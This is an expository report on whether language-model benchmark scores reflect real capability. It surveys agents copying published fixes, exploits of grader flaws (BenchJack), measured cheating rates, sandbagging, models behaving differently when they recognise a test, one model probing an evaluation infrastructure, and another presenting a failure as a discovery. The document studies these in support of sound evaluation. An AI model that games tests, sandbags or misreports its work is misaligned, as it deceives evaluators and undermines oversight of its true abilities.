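The disagreement is largely about whether the easiest way to raise a score also improves the objective. Traditional machine-learning benchmarks came with a fixed training set, so competitors had to find better methods of learning from the same data. Most language-model benchmarks provide only the test, and developers choose their own training data. Developers can still raise scores by finding better methods, but they can also add training examples that resemble the test, or try many versions of a model and pick one that scored highest by chance. ImageNet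 is therefore strong evidence that competition can produce progress under the older rules, but weaker evidence that a rising score on a current leaderboard reflects the same kind of progress.

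## Passing without doing the task, and behaving differently under test

The seventh premise is that both models attempted the tasks and did the ones they passed. An agent that can run programs and browse the web may find the answer or interfere with the grader instead of doing the work. A model that recognises that it is being tested may behave better than usual or try less hard. In all these cases, the score is a poor guide to how the model would handle a real task.

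### What counts as an unearned pass

An unearned pass is a result that the grader counts as a success although the model did not do the intended task. For example, the model may look up the answer, which requires access to it during the test, whereas contamination happens in training. Testers usually have a record of the model's commands, so they can often see what it did, remove the access and run the test again.

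NIST, the US standards agency, holds that a solution undermines measurement if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule and didn't know it was doing anything wrong. By this standard, finding the answer on the open web can be an unearned pass even when the rules allow browsing. If a benchmark is meant to measure how well an agent repairs code, copying the published repair doesn't show that the agent can do it. But some benchmarks test how well an agent uses everything around a real codebase, and Jain points out in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the same search may be good work there.

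| What the agent did | Earned? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Used a library function instead of writing its own | Yes, unless the task was to write one | It took a shorter route to the intended result |
| Read a program's documentation online while fixing a bug | Yes | Programmers work this way, and the agent still had to find the repair |
| Copied the published fix in a test of bug fixing | No | It did not work out the repair |
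| Wrote a wrong patch in good faith, which lax tests accepted | No | The fault lies with the grader, and the agent did not cheat |
| Looked for the answer, failed to find it, then solved the task | Yes | The search is relevant to the agent's conduct but did not affect the score |

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) separate deliberate exploitation from other unearned passes. They treat every pass as legitimate unless there is evidence against it. They call an unearned pass a violation only if the record shows how the agent got round the task, that it chose to do so, and that this affected the grade or was meant to. In one violation, an agent that was supposed to write tests for a program downloaded the project's own tests and copied them. Another pass was unearned but not a violation. The agent had retrieved only the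 opening words of a web article when it stated that a work of art was number 17 on the article's list.

Some of Luo and colleagues' verdicts are debatable. One agent wrote all seven tests that a task asked for, and they all worked, but it put them in a new file when the marking criteria required an existing one. The researchers count this as unearned, although the agent clearly could write the tests.

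### Near-perfect scores without solving a task

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, measured how high an agent could score if every pass counted, including those it got without doing the task. They built BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to search a benchmark for flaws and then write a program that exploits them. The program had to follow the benchmark's official procedure and could use only the information and actions available to a model in a normal run.

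BenchJack's results, reported in May 2026, cover ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. It found 219 flaws, and its programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks without solving a single task. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on fewer than 90% of the tasks. The near-perfect scores are an extreme case of scoring well without using the skill that the benchmarks are supposed to measure, although finding the flaws took skill of a different kind.

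Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes. Several involve poor separation between the agent and the grader, which may run on the same computer as the agent or rely on output that the agent could have altered. Others leave the answers within the agent's reach or give it more access than the task needs. The rest are weak checks, such as a scorer that accepts a loose text match or a model grader that an answer can mislead. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole benchmark. Poor separation did the most damage because one such flaw usually exposed every task.

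The audit shows that it was possible to cheat on these benchmarks, but not how anyone obtained a published score. A model that scored 80% on one of them may have done so without cheating. To find out whether models cheat, testers have to look at what they do when nobody tells them to.

### What models do unprompted

IQuest-Coder-V1 did exploit such a flaw. Its developers reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but Wang and colleagues write that the model got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the fix from the project's history, which the test environment had left available. Those answers accounted for about 20 points of the score, though the model might have solved some of the tasks anyway.

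Training can teach a model this habit because it rewards passing. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a model in training at the company Poolside whose score on SWE-Bench Pro rose by 20% over one weekend. Its new score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. The team became suspicious because its results on other benchmarks had not jumped, and they found that the answers were in the projects' histories.

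Several groups have measured how often models cheat, meaning that they take a route the task rules out, whether or not they intend to deceive anyone. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios of ordinary work. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order among the best models is uncertain, but chance cannot explain the gap of nearly 60 points between Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

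These rates can't be used to correct a benchmark score. Gray Swan counts misconduct that has little to do with passing a test, such as freeing up space by deleting a file that another team was using. Gemini 3.8 Flash may cheat far less, or more, on the coding benchmarks where it scores well.

Measured rates also vary with the tasks and with what the model can reach:

| Test | Models | Rate of cheating |
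|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's scenarios of ordinary work | 20 | 0.8% to 62.8% of runs |
| AISI's cybersecurity tasks | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% to 14.1% of runs, including failed attempts |
| Dreadnode's cybersecurity tasks | 22 | 37.1% of passes |

The second row comes from *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found that every model it tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, in The Next Web, gives the rates, each from 475 runs. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. The third row comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an audit of runs on 23 tasks for the security company Dreadnode. Models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved 26.1% without cheating. Kouremetis contrasts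 this with an earlier audit of the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench, in which NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs.

A model's surroundings can change its behaviour even when the task stays the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Reports of cheating rates should therefore describe the test conditions, just as reports of capability scores should.

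### Whether better models cheat more

Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. Their most striking results come from SWE-Bench Pro, where they compared models from the same developer on tasks that the models had passed. Among the Claude models, the share of these tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1. Among the GPT models, it rose from 2% for GPT-5.1 Codex to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

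Counting only passed tasks could make a newer model look more honest than it is, because if the model stops copying an answer and fails the task, that task is no longer counted. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5's violation rate was still 67%, so this effect explains little of the fall in violations. A bigger uncertainty is that the researchers did not give every model the same access to project histories and the web, so some of the improvement may come from tighter restrictions on that access.

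Other benchmarks showed much lower rates. No model exceeded 4% on MCP Atlas, a test of using outside tools, and the highest rate on Terminal-Bench was 13%. AISI found no correlation between capability and attempted cheating across developers, and suggests that training methods matter more. More capable models have more ways to cheat, but the two newest models in Scale AI's study are evidence that capable models don't necessarily use them.

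### How far scores fall when the answers are out of reach

Jain, who works at the coding company Cursor, compared two test environments to measure how much access to the answers had affected scores. The standard environment included each project's history and allowed web access. The stricter one removed the history until grading and blocked the web, except for a list of sites for installing software.

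| Model | SWE-Bench Pro, standard | SWE-Bench Pro, strict | Fall on SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 9.1 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | Less than 1 point lower | Less than 1 point |

The change also reordered the models. Among the 18 configurations that Jain lists for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth place to last, and Opus 4.6 at its highest effort setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. Cursor has an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark. But Cursor's own model, Composer, fell the most on SWE-Bench Pro, which makes the finding more credible.

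A model may be able to do a task even if it passed without doing it. A second model read Opus 4.8's runs on SWE-Bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful ones had retrieved the fix. If all of those counted as failures, the score would drop from 87% to about 32%. But the model scored 73% when it had to work without the fixes. If the whole drop from 87% to 73% came from tasks where it had retrieved the fix, it could solve roughly three-quarters of those tasks by itself.

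Of the three figures, 73% is therefore the best estimate of the model's ability to fix bugs, though the strict environment may have blocked some honest work or left other ways to find the answer. Jain also found that the model cheated more when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

### When a model recognises a test

In one of Jain's cases, an agent tried to reproduce a bug reported in 2019, but the installed copy of the program already contained the fix. The agent inferred that someone had fixed the bug and went looking for the solution. Here a clue that the task was artificial led to worse behaviour, though the same kind of clue may lead to better behaviour on a safety test.

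In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and ordinary use, and asked models to rate how likely each was to be a test. Given a random item from each group, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test higher 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Tests were easier to recognize in transcripts of agents at work than in chats.

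Suppose that a model misbehaves in a share u of runs when it does not recognise a test and in a share v when it does. If it recognises a share s of the tests, the measured rate is

(1 − s)u + sv

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it doesn't recognise as tests and 1% of those it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 8.2%. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the rate falls to 2.8%, even though the model would misbehave just as often in ordinary use. The safety score alone isn't enough to distinguish this from a real improvement.

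*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be a similar case. Training cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this belief reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests, though we can't tell from the experiment how much. The same doubt applies to Gray Swan's low cheating rates, which are also safety scores.

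A model can also score below its capability by deliberately underperforming, which evaluators call sandbagging. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could follow an instruction to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while maintaining their scores on general tests. Such a model's capability is unchanged under the definition adopted earlier, which counts only tasks that the model attempts. A low score on a test of dangerous ability may therefore mean either that the model can't do the task or that it isn't trying.

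A model may also guess wrongly about what a test is for. Forkast reports on a sandbagging test of GPT-5.6 Sol by Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems. In about 70% of the samples where the model tried to work out what the evaluators wanted, it was completely wrong about what they were measuring. When a model guesses wrongly, recognizing a test can raise or lower its score, so an evaluator can't correct for the effect by assuming that the model always makes itself look good.

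Evaluators can compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it does not, or remove details that make a task look artificial. But a model can recognise a test without saying so. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their visible reasoning, so a model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it did not recognise one. If evaluators suspect sandbagging, a little more training on the task may recover the missing ability, as it did in the experiments with password-locked models.

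### Isolation, and instructions not to cheat

Putting answers out of an agent's reach is the most dependable way to stop it from looking them up. Isolating the agent also protects other people's systems. In one AISI test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation infrastructure.

Isolating a model from the web and a project's history makes a benchmark less valid, because programmers normally have both. Isolation suits benchmarks built from old public bugs, because the answers are already online. Benchmarks with private tasks can allow more normal working conditions. Isolation also doesn't stop a model from using answers it memorised in training.

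Telling a model not to cheat is easier but less reliable. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still got passes by cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test infrastructure. Four models cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt, but with only 23 runs per model for each prompt, some of those increases may be due to chance.

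### Reading the transcripts

Reviewing transcripts of a model's runs can reveal exploits nobody anticipated. AISI checks transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated its results. NIST had too many transcripts for people to read, so it uses language models as reviewers instead, with a list of known kinds of cheating for each benchmark and a category for anything else.

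Model reviewers are good at detecting cheating when the evidence is clear, but borderline cases are harder. *EvilGenie* (2025) compared methods of detecting cheating on programming problems and found that a model judge was highly effective in clear cases, while extra hidden tests added little. Two of the Scale AI researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, violations and other unearned passes, and they disagreed about eight. Their automated reviewers matched the human verdict on all of the other 31, but this doesn't show how well the reviewers judge runs that people disagree about.

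Asking a model what it did is not a reliable way to find out whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules.

### Repairing a benchmark and running it again

A repair can block an exploit without fixing the underlying flaw. After a coding agent patched the ten benchmarks in the BenchJack study, almost all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. On others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the flaw was in the design, and small code changes could not separate the agent from the grader.

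Repeated repairs worked better on the four sounder benchmarks. After three rounds, BenchJack could exploit fewer than 10% of their tasks, and none in WebArena or OSWorld. A different attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed.

Luo and colleagues repaired three tasks and then had agents attempt them again. On one, an early repair removed the answer from the project's history but left a copy of the hidden test elsewhere. The repair seemed to work when they replayed the old exploit, but one of seven new attempts found the copy. On another task, three models had downloaded a description of a robot that they were supposed to reconstruct. With the network blocked, only one of nine new attempts passed, which showed that the task was possible. If none had passed, the testers could not have known whether the task was just hard or their repair had broken it.

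### Scores with and without the disqualified runs

Testers can count unearned passes as successes, count them as failures or leave those tasks out. The table shows the results of each rule for Scale AI's samples from SWE-Bench Pro, with one attempt per model per task.

| Model | Tasks | Passes | Unearned | Counted as successes | Counted as failures | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 70 | 52 | 39 | 74% | 19% | 42% |
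| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70 | 36 | 4 | 51% | 46% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 104 | 73 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 104 | 96 | 4 | 92% | 88% | 92% |

Both newer models have lower official scores than their predecessors but far more earned passes, so the official scores would make progress look like decline. Counting unearned passes as failures corrects this but probably exaggerates the improvement, because the older models could have solved some of the tasks whose answers they copied. Leaving tasks out can be worse. GPT-5.6 Sol keeps a perfect score when 73 of its 104 tasks are left out, because it failed none of the others. The GPT sample is also unrepresentative, since GPT-5.1 Codex passed all 104 tasks too.

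Fable 5.1 scores between 46% and 51% whichever rule applies, while Fable 5's score could be anywhere from 19% to 74%. When cheating is common, the range can be too wide to support any conclusion.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the result depended on how METR counted cheating. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the human working time needed for tasks the model can complete half the time. R&D World reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Leaving the cheating attempts out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this removed data from some of the most informative tasks. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Only new runs in a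 repaired environment could show how the model would have done on those tasks without the exploits.

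## Checking scores against other evidence

A benchmark with sound tasks, fair test conditions and honest developers can still measure something other than the capability its makers intended. Ruling out faults removes reasons to distrust a score, but evidence that it reflects the intended capability has to come from other measurements.

### Agreement, difference and prediction

Psychologists look for convergent, discriminant and predictive evidence. Convergent evidence means that scores agree with other measures of the same ability. Discriminant evidence means that they are less strongly related to measures of different abilities. Donald Campbell, of Campbell's law, and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that a good test needs both. Predictive evidence means that scores successfully forecast a result outside the test.

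Kearns uses mathematics benchmarks to explain why agreement between benchmarks is not enough to show that they measure a particular skill. If MATH and FrontierMath both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other. But if MATH scores agreed just as well with scores on a history quiz, the agreement would be evidence of a general skill at benchmarks rather than of mathematical skill.

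Convergent evidence is easy to find in AI. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared models' results on 12 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. Discriminant evidence was much weaker, because the four benchmarks that test professional or agentic work, such as customer service and command-line tasks, correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other.

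Separate indices for different subjects provide some evidence of whether benchmarks measure distinct abilities. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index and also calculates versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. If both subject indices measured only general ability, the same model should lead on both. However, the gaps are small, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) put Fable 5.1's overall score at 166 in *The Epoch Brief*, two points above Lee's figure. Differences of two or three points therefore deserve little weight.

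Predictive evidence is the rarest, because someone has to collect results from outside the benchmark. *RehearsalBench* (Siddiqui and Perera, 2026) collected such results for a benchmark on which models forecast the effects of changes in simulated call centres. In 89% of pairs of models, the one that ranked higher on the benchmark also better forecast the effects of real changes in organisations.

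### What benchmark makers check

Many benchmark makers offer little evidence of this kind. For their review, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected and assessed 445 that introduced a benchmark.

Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure. Nearly half of the definitions were contested, so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that experts broadly accept. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared their benchmark with similar ones. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

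The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their tasks resembled real ones. The review also required judgement, and two reviewers who assessed the same 46 papers agreed moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review excluded benchmarks that companies had published without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems.

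| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Well, though it doesn't separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
| Measure that and nothing else | Partly: arithmetic slips can cost marks, and the calculator its makers gave their own model is not part of the benchmark |
| Choose items that represent the whole task | Well, but it needs reworded versions of its questions |
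| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Not an issue, because its makers wrote new problems |
| Prepare for contamination | Poorly: it needs hidden items and a marker text that would reveal copying |
| Use statistics to compare models | Well, with repeated runs and standard deviations |
| Analyse the models' errors | Not done |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Partly: it doesn't explain how school problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

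They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of school mathematics but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support.

Problems from AIME, a math competition that bans calculators, use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on them and still struggle with the larger numbers found in most practical calculations. Testing the model on more AIME problems would not reveal this weakness.

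### Estimating an ability from many benchmarks

Combining imperfect benchmarks improves the estimate of an ability only if their errors differ. Statisticians treat the ability as a hidden quantity that influences many scores. The simplest way to do this is a factor model:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of a model's scores and f is the list of its hidden abilities, called factors. L contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each ability affects each score. The last term, e, is whatever the abilities don't explain, such as trouble with one benchmark's answer format. Researchers observe only x and estimate the rest from how scores rise and fall together across many AI models. A good mathematics benchmark should have a high loading on the factor it shares with other mathematics benchmarks and low loadings on the others.

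Item response theory, which can also help to find mislabelled questions, applies the same idea to single items. Each model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty β on the same scale. The probability of a right answer is

p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β)))

where c is the chance of guessing correctly and α is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. Suppose that an item has four options, so c is 0.25, and that α is 1. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly. The chance is 91% for a model two units more able and 34% for a model two units less able.

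With language models, the main factor tends to reflect model size, because larger models do better at almost everything. Kearns describes an earlier study of 29 models by Burnell and colleagues, in which the main factor, labelled "comprehension", correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

Kearns's structured capabilities model therefore includes size explicitly:

ability = w × log(size) + the model's own deviation

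score = loadings × abilities + error

The weight w measures how much an ability grows with model size. The deviation raises the ability estimate for a small model that does better than its size would suggest. Kearns also transforms the scores so that they follow an S-shaped curve, like the one in item response theory, since accuracy can't rise above 100%. The data covered 4,395 open models and 19 groups of tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Zhu reports that removing the effect of size cut the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained only part of the agreement.

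The method has limits that don't apply to human testing. Developers tend to release only the models that test well, so the models on a leaderboard are not a fair sample of all models. Leading companies also rarely publish the size of their models, so this exact approach can't be used for the systems people most want to compare.

### One inflated score, and many

Comparing benchmarks can expose an inflated score if the inflation affects only one of them. Suppose models P, Q and R take four mathematics tests, and model S is exactly as good as Q.

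| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50 | 45 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| Q | 60 | 55 | 65 | 60 | 60 |
| R | 70 | 65 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| S, inflated on Test 4 only | 60 | 55 | 65 | 80 | 65 |
| S, inflated on every test | 80 | 75 | 85 | 80 | 80 |

S matches Q on the first three tests, which suggests that S should score 60 on Test 4. It scored 80, which is 20 points higher than expected but raises its average across the four tests by only 5 points. The team at Poolside used a similar check to catch its model copying answers.

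If S gained 20 points on every test, nothing in the table would look wrong. Its scores have the same pattern as everyone else's, and S simply appears to be better than R. To see why, write the score of model i on test j as

sᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ

where a is the model's ability, b is how easy the test is and c is anything particular to that model on that test. An inflated score on one test shows up in c. If the inflation is the same on every test, adding it to a fits the data equally well, and no calculation can separate the two. Inflation that is the same for every model on one test looks like an easier test and goes into b, where it does no harm to the ranking.

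Scores on different tests are sometimes inflated together. Newer models' lead over older ones on multiple-choice tests almost disappeared when researchers changed the question format. In a factor model fitted only to the multiple-choice scores, much of that lead would have counted as ability.

A score that stands out also doesn't prove cheating, because S might be better at whatever Test 4 covers, such as geometry. Testers would need new geometry problems to find out.

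### Two tests of validity that disagreed

Zhu's study shows how much the answer can depend on the kind of evidence researchers use. Zhu asked whether the four benchmarks of professional work measure anything that the other eight don't. The data came from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in July 2026, where 96 model configurations had results on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once.

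Zhu used the structural test to check whether the professional benchmarks had a separate factor. He removed the part of each score that the model's release date could predict, then kept only factors that explained more variation than factors from the same amount of random data would. Only one factor passed. The second had a value of 0.91, below the required 1.57, so the professional benchmarks had no factor of their own.

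The predictive test hid one professional benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. A simple average of the 11 explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant, so by this test the scores reflected more than one ability.

Zhu concludes that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should state which test it passed, and recommends running both the structural and the predictive test. That is good advice, but the two results are less contradictory than they look, because the structural test requires a second ability to be large, while the predictive test requires it only to be useful. The predictive result also doesn't show that professional benchmarks are special, since three factors improved the predictions for the eight other benchmarks by slightly more. Zhu acknowledges that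 hiding all four professional benchmarks at once would have been a stricter test. The advantage also reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall.

The main factor also rose with release date, which accounted for about half of its variation. Leaderboard data can't separate real progress from score inflation shared by newer models, because either would produce this pattern.

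### Whether rankings outlast scores

Perhaps users of benchmarks should pay less attention to models' scores and more to their rankings. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". He argues that accuracy figures don't carry over from one dataset to another, even a similar one, but that rankings do to a surprising degree.

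The best evidence is an experiment called ImageNot, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems describes in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers built a dataset that matched ImageNet in size and number of classes but was otherwise as different as possible. People had carefully checked ImageNet's images, whereas the researchers chose ImageNot's from a noisy web crawl using only the captions. They then trained well-known image models from scratch on ImageNot. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each model's improvement over earlier ones was about the same size.

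The rebuilt ImageNet test set supports the same conclusion. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that on one version of it, scored with a lenient rule that gives a model five guesses, the 13 best models lost between 0.5 and 1.0 points and none moved more than one place in the ranking. Elsewhere in the project, the drop was 11–14%. The size of the drop therefore depended heavily on the choice of images and scoring rule, while the order of the models barely changed.

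The formula for sᵢⱼ suggests why. The difference between two models on the same test is

s₁ⱼ − s₂ⱼ = (a₁ − a₂) + (c₁ⱼ − c₂ⱼ)

The easiness of the test, b, cancels out when models are compared on the same test. A harder dataset lowers every model's score but doesn't change their order, unless the models' particular advantages on that test, c, are large compared with the difference in ability. On ImageNot, every model learned from the same training images, which kept those advantages small, and the differences in ability were fairly large. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the experiment compared six methods that had each improved on earlier ImageNet results, and such methods are easier to rank than today's leading language models, whose scores are often within a point of each other.

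Hardt accepts that the old stability of model rankings doesn't extend to multi-task benchmarks for language models. Adding a weak model or changing the scoring rule can invert rankings on a single set of results, even without a new dataset.

Benchmarks of the same skill can rank language models differently. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found this for GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings agreed much better after every model practiced the task, using a method that needs no separate training data. On another pair of benchmarks, where the rankings already matched, practice left them unchanged. This suggests that unequal preparation was one cause of the disagreement, which is consistent with the formula.

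Evidence from the language-model era also supports Hardt's thesis. Zhu cites a price index for AI models based on benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks flagged for contamination left the ranking of a wide range of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but shifted the index by 0.49 log points a year, or a factor of about 1.6.

The thesis holds best when two benchmarks test the same skill, the models have had similar preparation, and the differences between the models are large. Comparisons among this year's best models usually fail at least one of these conditions, while a comparison of one of them with a model from three years ago usually meets them all, except perhaps similar preparation.

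### Comparing scores with real work

Benchmarks can share the same faults, so agreement between their scores is limited evidence of capability. Performance on real work is a better check, though it costs more and takes longer to grade.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research and designing graphics. Epoch AI graded the results against the standards it applies to employees. The top scorers were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, whose work met 65% of the criteria.

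Hong and colleagues stress that work at 65% is still a failure, because Epoch would reject or revise it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a discovery about the models it was testing. A benchmark that gave credit for each completed step might not have reflected how badly this error damaged the result.

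The next round tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. Those two roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

An index can predict work performance well across all models and still not help in choosing between two that tie. Since these two have the same index score, the whole 17-point gap comes from things the index leaves out, or from chance. With so few tasks, chance could account for much of it. If there were 11 tasks again, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error would be about 7.5 points and a 17-point gap would only just be significant.

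Other work-based tests can also give different results. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but finds it poor at software engineering. Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation, while GDPx's makers chose fields where they expect advanced models to matter most. A law firm would learn more from GDPx's legal tasks than from either overall ranking.

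Epoch also changes its set of tasks as models improve. It dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping such tasks keeps the test informative, but it makes the average score understate how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

Neither test measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers can measure this by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI and comparing the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that in such trials, people in the group without AI may use it anyway, and the developer may update the model partway through. A result for one model and one group of users may also not apply to others.

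### Forecasting real changes

RehearsalBench compares a benchmark ranking directly with real outcomes. Siddiqui and Perera built a simulator of bank call centres from historical call records and used it to create 14 fictional banks. Each model had to forecast the effect of a change at a bank, such as cutting staff or introducing an AI voice agent. The simulator replayed the same calls with and without the change, so the researchers knew its effect in the simulation.

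Twelve models then made forecasts about 33 real changes, including software teams adopting AI coding assistants and new arrangements in government call centres. In 89% of the 66 possible pairs of models, the model with the higher benchmark score was also the better forecaster. Ranking the models by price gave the right order for 67% of pairs, and LMArena's ranking did so for 60% of the 55 pairs it covered.

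The models might have remembered what happened in the real cases. The researchers disguised the organisations and dates, but at least one model still flagged the source of 37 of the 38 cases they first considered. So they asked each model about the outcomes and excluded 29 combinations of model and case where the model seemed to know the answer. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.92. When they also excluded every case whose source a model had identified, it was still 0.83, so memory is unlikely to explain the result.

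The result is good evidence of predictive validity, but the 89% figure is less precise than it sounds. The 66 pairs involve only 12 models, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.50 to 0.92. The evidence that the models differed on the real changes was also weak (p = 0.07). Price and LMArena are weak baselines, since neither is meant to measure forecasting. A general capability index would have been a stronger baseline, and it might have done nearly as well because most benchmarks agree closely.

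The models' judgement of their own uncertainty was part of what carried over. Each forecast included a range that should contain the true effect 80% of the time, and models whose ranges were reliable in the simulation tended to have reliable ranges for the real changes too (a correlation of 0.78). But a manager who used the ranking to choose a model could still be badly misled by its estimates. In the simulation, every model expected a voice agent to cause about five times as many extra repeat calls as the agent actually caused.

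### Publishing the result on every item

Many of these checks require more than an overall score. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should publish each question, the model's answer, the test conditions and the grade. Testers already produce this information whenever they run a benchmark, but usually discard it after calculating the average. The paper's archive, OpenEval, holds 10.7 million answers from 444 models to more than 160,000 questions.

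To find weak items, researchers calculate the correlation between whether models answer an item correctly and how well they do on the rest of the benchmark. One MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84, so it separated strong models from weak ones very well. Others had correlations that were near zero or negative, which is a reason to check them for ambiguous wording or an error in the answer key.

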